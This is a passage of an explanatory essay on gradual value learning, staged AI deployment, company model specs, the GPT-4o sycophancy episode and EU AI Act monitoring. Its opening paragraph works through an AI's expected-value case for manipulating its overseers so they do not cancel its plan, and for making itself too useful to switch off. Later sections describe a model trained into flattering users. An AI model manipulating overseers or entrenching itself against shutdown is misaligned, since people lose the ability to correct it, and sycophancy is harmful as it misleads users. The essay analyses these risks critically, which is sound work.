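Suppose there are 1,000 overseers in a population of 8 billion, and the AI has a plan that it thinks will improve every person's life by one unit. If there is a 1% chance that the overseers will cancel the plan, the AI expects to gain 80 million units by manipulating them so that they don't. Even if the manipulation made each overseer's life worse by 1,000 units, the total loss would be 1 million units. The AI could also make itself so useful that nobody would dare to switch it off.

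Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common such settled goals are in real systems. An AI that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would lose something by manipulating them, and the loss would not become negligible in a large population. Designers who can't keep an AI uncertain about its goal forever might therefore still give it good reason to doubt that it will pursue that goal without mistakes.

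### Whether slightly wrong values must lead to disaster

If people lose the ability to correct an AI, the outcome depends on how bad its remaining errors are. Yudkowsky argues that human value is *fragile*, meaning that a future optimised for nearly the right values could be almost worthless. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated for ever.

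The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the general argument for this in *An even deeper atheism*. It is an extreme case of extremal Goodhart, in which the slightly wrong values and the right ones no longer agree at all. The best state by the wrong values would then be no better, by the right ones, than a state picked at random.

Carlsmith says this argument is not airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. It doesn't always break down. For example, the recommendation system lost little when it gave two attributes half their proper weight.

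He also points out that the argument applies to people as well as machines, since people's values differ too. Some of his friends would be content with a future of pure bliss in simulated worlds, which Yudkowsky considers a ruined future. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups agree on much in ordinary life, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians would accept an empty one. Taken far enough, the argument implies that people should not even trust their own future selves, since reading a book might change their values slightly.

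Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many people, given control of the future, would create something far better than a worthless universe. If he is right, small differences in values are not always fatal, and researchers could study disagreements between people to learn which ones matter. But his view is untested, because nobody has ever had unlimited power, and the record of people who had a great deal of it is not encouraging.

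How much an AI leaves for people could depend on whether its own wants can be satisfied. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between its own projects and people's, and gives people's projects a tenth as much weight. If every unit is as useful as the last, it will give people nothing. If returns diminish so that value grows with the logarithm of resources, it will give them about 9 units. In a much richer world, 9% might be more than people have today. But they would still depend on the AI's continued goodwill, which many would consider a serious loss in itself.

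### Harm from many small changes

A long series of slightly harmful changes can also badly damage a society, even if people approve each one and no AI resists correction. Making each change smaller can make the problem worse.

Suppose the family notices a drop in the value of its week only if it is at least 0.25. True value peaks at 5 when the program plans 10 hours. If the program adds 2 hours at a time, the family misses the fall to 4.8 at 12 hours but notices the fall to 4.2 at 14. If it adds half an hour at a time, each loss is too small to notice until the program reaches 15.5 hours, when the value has fallen to about 3.5.

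The family would do better to compare each week with the best week so far. With half-hour steps, it would notice the loss at 12.5 hours, where the value is still 4.7. A society could likewise compare the present with conditions ten or twenty years earlier, not only with last year. But some of the people who remember those conditions will have died, and the others may have changed their standards, as the children did when they began to prefer ready meals.

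Approving changes one at a time also hides how they interact. If ten government departments each let an AI change one feature of how people live, society as a whole may leave the observed range even though each change stays within it.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual loss of human influence fits this pattern. If people hand over 5% of their remaining decisions to AI each year, after 20 years they will make 36% of the decisions they once made. Each transfer may save time and produce better decisions. Clark connects this loss of influence to what Russell calls *enfeeblement*, in which people come to depend on systems that decide for them. People might be able to reverse every transfer at first, but they eventually lose that ability if they stop practising the skills those decisions require.

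A limit on the total amount of change could catch drift that a limit on each step would miss. For instance, a government might require a full review each time machines took over another tenth of the decisions in a field. A permanent limit would be harder to justify, because it would also stop changes people would welcome. A review only helps if people can still refuse, which becomes harder once hospitals or courts cannot operate without the AI.

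### Competition between developers

The option to wait is worth less to a company that might lose its market in the meantime. Suppose a company faces the same numbers as in the AI tutor example, where waiting for good information was worth 1.35 and going ahead at once was worth 1. Suppose also that a rival will take the whole market if it launches first. If the chance of the rival launching first is above 26%, the company does better by going ahead, even though society would still prefer it to wait. If the company waits and the rival launches something harmful and permanent, the company loses its market without preventing the harm.

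Yudkowsky and Soares describe competing AI companies as climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. Barak thinks experience with AI so far doesn't support this picture. He expects accidents of increasing size on the way up. But accidents help only if companies respond to them, and a company that stopped after every accident would fall behind those that carried on.

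*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish developers should accept even more risk. It adds that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, if a technique halves the risk of each launch but leads three times as many developers to launch, the total risk rises by about half.

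*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* argues that if AGI spreads widely, someone will eventually run a powerful system without safeguards, however careful the others are. Its main concern is that researchers will have too little time to try methods, fail and try again. Decades would allow this, but the paper predicts disaster within five years, and perhaps within months, of the point at which a developer could build an AI that does scientific research as well as people can.

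Having several developers also has advantages. Barak expects people to use one generation of AI to defend themselves against the next, and a mistake in one company's value model may not appear in another's. Neither solves the problem of drift, though. If twenty companies each make a small, carefully tested change to society in the same month, the total change may be too large for anyone to evaluate.

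### The cost of delay

Delaying advanced AI also puts lives at risk, because about 170,000 people die every day and the technology might prevent many future deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but the patient could die during the wait.

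Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. If it succeeds, it keeps their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure x, launching increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. If a successful launch would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

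That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. If m₀ is the yearly risk of death before launch, m₁ the risk after a successful launch and r the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk of failure, his assumptions imply that people should launch once the risk of failure has fallen to:

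(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table gives some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, together with the risk at which this formula favours launching.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Launch once risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
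| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

When research is slow, launching is best under the formula even at a very high risk, because more people would die during the wait than the research would save. Many people would consider a 69% chance of killing everyone unacceptable for any benefit, and some of the assumptions behind the figure are easy to question. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the formula's best wait is zero, but it becomes 29 years if people value later years of life less, at a discount of 3% a year. The best time also differs between people, because someone who is 85 or seriously ill has much less to lose from an early launch than a healthy child.

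The largest omission is future generations. Human extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay of some decades would barely affect how many people could live. Bostrom mentions his earlier argument that even a very long delay that makes extinction less likely can be worthwhile if future people count equally. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view. The results are therefore best understood as an estimate of how much people alive now would lose from delay, which is a lot, and not as a recommendation to hurry.

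In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, and then to slow down as they use up the easier ideas. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to continue the safety work if it keeps failing.

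These tests can usually distinguish a terrible system from a fairly safe one, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Laboratory tests would also miss harms that appear only after years of use, like the damage to children in the example of the AI tutors. Bostrom treats deployment as a single event for simplicity, though he thinks his main points also apply to a gradual process. Unlike a single launch, a gradual process lets people gain some of the benefits while most of the risk is still avoidable.

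Deploying narrow AI systems early could make waiting for powerful ones much less harmful, most clearly in medicine. Bostrom calculates that if a limited medical AI made it possible to cut the death rate by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer superintelligence would involve less risk of death than waiting 10 years does now. But he doubts that deaths will fall this much so quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people around the world.

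A badly designed pause can also do harm. Development may move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, and a pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to accept another when they need it. If companies stop training AI but continue to improve hardware and algorithms, the next system they train could be far more capable than the last, and the pause would have caused the kind of sudden jump in ability it was intended to prevent. People would then have had no practice with the systems in between.

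## Staged release as AI companies and governments practise it

AI companies already release their systems in stages and correct them between stages. Gradual value learning requires that each step be limited, that people learn something from it, that they have time to respond before the next step, and that they can reverse it. As of late 2026, the companies come fairly close to meeting these conditions for a model's behaviour in a single conversation or task, but they are much further from meeting them for the combined effect of all those conversations and tasks on society.

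### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its staged release policy *iterative deployment*. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is better than a sudden one because it gives governments time to understand and regulate the technology, and lets people "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". That last reason is close to gradual value learning, because it assumes people form some of their preferences about AI only by living with it.

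In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in one jump. On that view, current systems are only practice for that moment, and it makes sense to treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from deploying the current one. It accepts that lessons from earlier models may not apply to later ones, and that it may have to limit some models to trusted users or release only the tools an AI has developed.

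Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported that he thinks OpenAI's statement makes the company more likely to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, which was already a kind of iterative deployment. The burden of proof matters because slow harms rarely produce incontrovertible evidence early. OpenAI's statement does say that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, so the disagreement is about what the company would do when the evidence was weak.

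The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, calls OpenAI's document strong given its assumptions, several of which he rejects. The document also contains a tension. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's does from the world of the 1500s, and expects the transformation to begin within a few years, so people would live through a large change even if AI's abilities grew in small steps.

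### What the companies tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and to do nothing if two of the spec's most basic rules conflicted.

The October 2026 revision deals more directly with value learning. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the aim is for models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations while staying faithful to what people intend.

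Several of the new rules limit what a model may do with its guesses about people. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that a model should keep what a user said apart from what it inferred, and should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference never outranks an explicit instruction of the same or higher authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks first if the bank details on a bill have changed. The sandwich drone would have needed a similar rule, because it relied on its own confidence to decide whether to ask.

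Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" is least useful in the cases its users didn't foresee. A model that privately decides what someone really wants, or what a future society should choose, replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI had already said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. The new Spec also requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a test.

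Mowshowitz welcomes the section on oversight but regrets that OpenAI now lets users explicitly switch off the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. He notes that the change may make little practical difference. It is still a step in the wrong direction for gradual value learning, because the user who switches off the rule may not be the person who bears the side effects. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases.

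Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, which since January 2026 has put more weight on character and judgment than on rules. It makes an exception for oversight, where Claude should give very high priority during the present period of AI development to not undermining people's ability to correct it. Anthropic describes this as insurance against flaws in its training of Claude. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when it reasons about ethics, but should keep a very strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways. Before a destructive action, it should consider pausing for a person to confirm, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

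In the off-switch game, a very confident robot would act without waiting for correction, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI ask a model to defer however confident it is. Anthropic also asks its models to behave conventionally by default. This resembles keeping an AI close to a trusted person's choices, but without a quantilizer's mathematical guarantee. The companies can train models to follow these rules but can't ensure that they will, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect them. The rules also apply to one model doing one task, so a million copies could each act conventionally and still change how a country works.

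### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Seven weeks after Fortune reported Brundage's criticism, OpenAI had to decide on weak evidence whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly candid account of what followed.

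The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 6 and a flattering one at 5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them at 5 and 8. The frank answer scores higher overall until the ratings count for a quarter of the total. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery whenever the choice arises. A small change in weights can therefore cause a large change in behaviour, as Wolf and colleagues warned about reinforcement learning in general.

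The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new model while others kept the old one, and those with the new model seemed to like it. The company released the update because of these results and later called that decision "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check because it relied largely on users' approval, which the new reward signal also used, so the two shared a bias.

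A test like this can also miss rare harm. If an update seriously hurt one user in a thousand, a test on 10,000 people would include about ten of them, too few to noticeably affect the average. At the same rate, releasing the update to 500 million people would seriously hurt 500,000.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
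| Sunday 27 April | Decided the model was not behaving acceptably and, late that night, changed its standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its longer account |

The first remedy came about three days after the release began, and the full reversal took about five. OpenAI has not said how many people used the faulty version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, which is a rough upper limit because not all of them would have used the updated model in those few days.

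OpenAI could reverse the update quickly, within five days, because it had kept the old version and could see the problem in users' reactions. But it took too large a step, going from a small test to a full release in two days and then spending two days watching for trouble. If it had watched while only a twentieth of users had the update, it could have spared the rest.

Restoring the earlier model did not undo the update's effects on people who had already used it. The faulty model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI acknowledged possible risks to mental health. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compares OpenAI's statements with its actions, starts from a newspaper article about chatbot users whose conversations had sent them "spiraling". People had reported similar cases before the update, so it is hard to say how much of that harm came from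 the few days it was in use.

OpenAI gave two explanations that bear on value learning. In its first statement, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later added that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier. In 2023 the company had looked forward to society and AI evolving together. By 2025 this had happened, and people ordinarily used ChatGPT in ways that the tests didn't cover.

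Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B test results are good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an extra trial phase with volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce small updates as well as large ones.

A later case suggests that smaller steps help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of its own staff a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The experience supports iterative deployment, as OpenAI concluded, but it also means that a second set of tests had missed something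 important, and that the company found out only because people were using the model.

### One model with two kinds of access

A company can also limit a step by restricting who takes part, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its most capable models. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations received an early version of Claude Mythos from April. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a successor in two forms. In collaboration with the US government, Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. Everyone else could use Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain topics, such as some kinds of hacking, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously and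 said they took effect in under 5% of sessions.

Anthropic kept and widened this arrangement in its release of 9 November 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos, and the company verifies them before granting access.

Restricted access works well against dangers from a few malicious people. It lets defenders fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities, and the company can withdraw access from anyone who abuses it. It does much less about a faulty model of human values, because the conversations that might slowly change people's opinions, habits or jobs are mostly ordinary ones that safeguards don't need to block. The ability to hold those conversations reached the whole public in a single step. The early users were also unrepresentative.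 For example, a bank's security team can report whether the model finds software flaws, but not whether teenagers confide in it instead of their friends.

A company can withdraw a model only while it runs the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and modify them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI says that before sharing a model this way, a developer should consider how a malicious person could alter it.

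### Monitoring duties in the European Union

The companies adopted the arrangements above voluntarily, but the European Union's AI Act makes some monitoring compulsory. A company that supplies a *high-risk* AI system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as people use it, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. If the company learns of a serious incident, it must tell the authorities, usually within 15 days. It must also correct, disable or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. High-risk uses include recruitment, policing and some software in schools, such as programs that assess pupils to steer what they learn next, so the AI tutors in the earlier example would probably count.

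Most of these duties were to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A school system that adopts AI tutors now will therefore have used them for at least a year before the Act requires the tutors' supplier to monitor them.

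Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which took effect in August 2025 and were not postponed by the amendment. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce *systemic risks*, and report serious incidents. The legal definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on society as a whole, so it is wide enough to cover the concerns of gradual value learning. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, is narrower. It lists four risks that companies must assess in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Of these, only manipulation is close to the concern that an AI will change the people it learns from.

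Incident reporting has a similar gap. The Act defines a serious incident as an event or malfunction that leads to harm such as a death, a breakdown of critical infrastructure or a violation of fundamental rights. A company can date and report a breakdown, but there is no single event to report if pupils read slightly less well each year or people gradually stop disagreeing with their chatbots.

### Whether anyone measures effects on society

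OpenAI counts *societal disruption* as one of three broad kinds of failure, alongside misuse and misaligned AI, and its examples include shifts in a society's dominant values and norms. But the release process it described after the GPT-4o episode did not test for such shifts. It covered abilities such as mathematics and coding, experts' impressions, misuse by malicious users, dangers such as biological weapons, and the reactions of a small group of users. Only the last of these examines the people who use the model rather than the model itself.

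Companies do carry out some research on users. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a randomised trial in which about 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks while researchers tracked loneliness and emotional dependence. A month later, OpenAI released the sycophantic update. The company was gathering some of the right evidence, but it admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of how it decided on releases, so the findings could not stop a launch.

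A company that already runs A/B tests could improve on this with little extra effort. It could leave a small group of willing users on the old version for a year and compare how they and users of the new version sleep, work, argue and vote, instead of comparing their ratings for a few days. The two groups would still influence each other, like the comparison towns in the earlier example, and the comparison would miss changes that reach everyone at once, such as employers hiring fewer trainees.

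OpenAI replies that societies will have to find democratic ways to decide the larger trade-offs. That is a reasonable limit on a company's authority, and the new Model Spec also applies it to the models. But voters and parliaments need evidence to decide, and the companies hold most of the records of what people ask AI to do and how those requests change from month to month.

### How long people have between releases

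Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, followed by Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2 on 9 November, an average of about 11 weeks between versions. OpenAI kept a similar pace in 2025, making five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year.

Eleven weeks between releases is enough time to find many faults in a model's conversations, and the fault in GPT-4o was found in less than a week, but most effects on a society take longer to appear. The trial of X's ranking lasted only seven weeks, but its results appeared three years later. If AI tutors did damage that took eight years to show, a company releasing at this pace would have put out about 38 more versions by then. Researchers would struggle to tell which version had caused the damage, and nobody would have studied the version then in schools for long.

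Outside reviewers also have little time. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying that this was Anthropic's first release since a third-party report. That report, which the evaluation group METR had published only four days earlier, assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic may well have known the findings sooner, but the public had almost no chance to discuss them before the release.

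Anthropic concedes in its constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It argues that, since others will build powerful AI anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. OpenAI responds to the criticism that it moves too fast by saying that frequent releases keep each step small. This argument has some merit, because if a company's research continues at the same speed, releasing half as often makes each step twice as large. Longer intervals would help most if the company also slowed the growth in its models' abilities, or used the time to find out how people's lives had changed since the last release.
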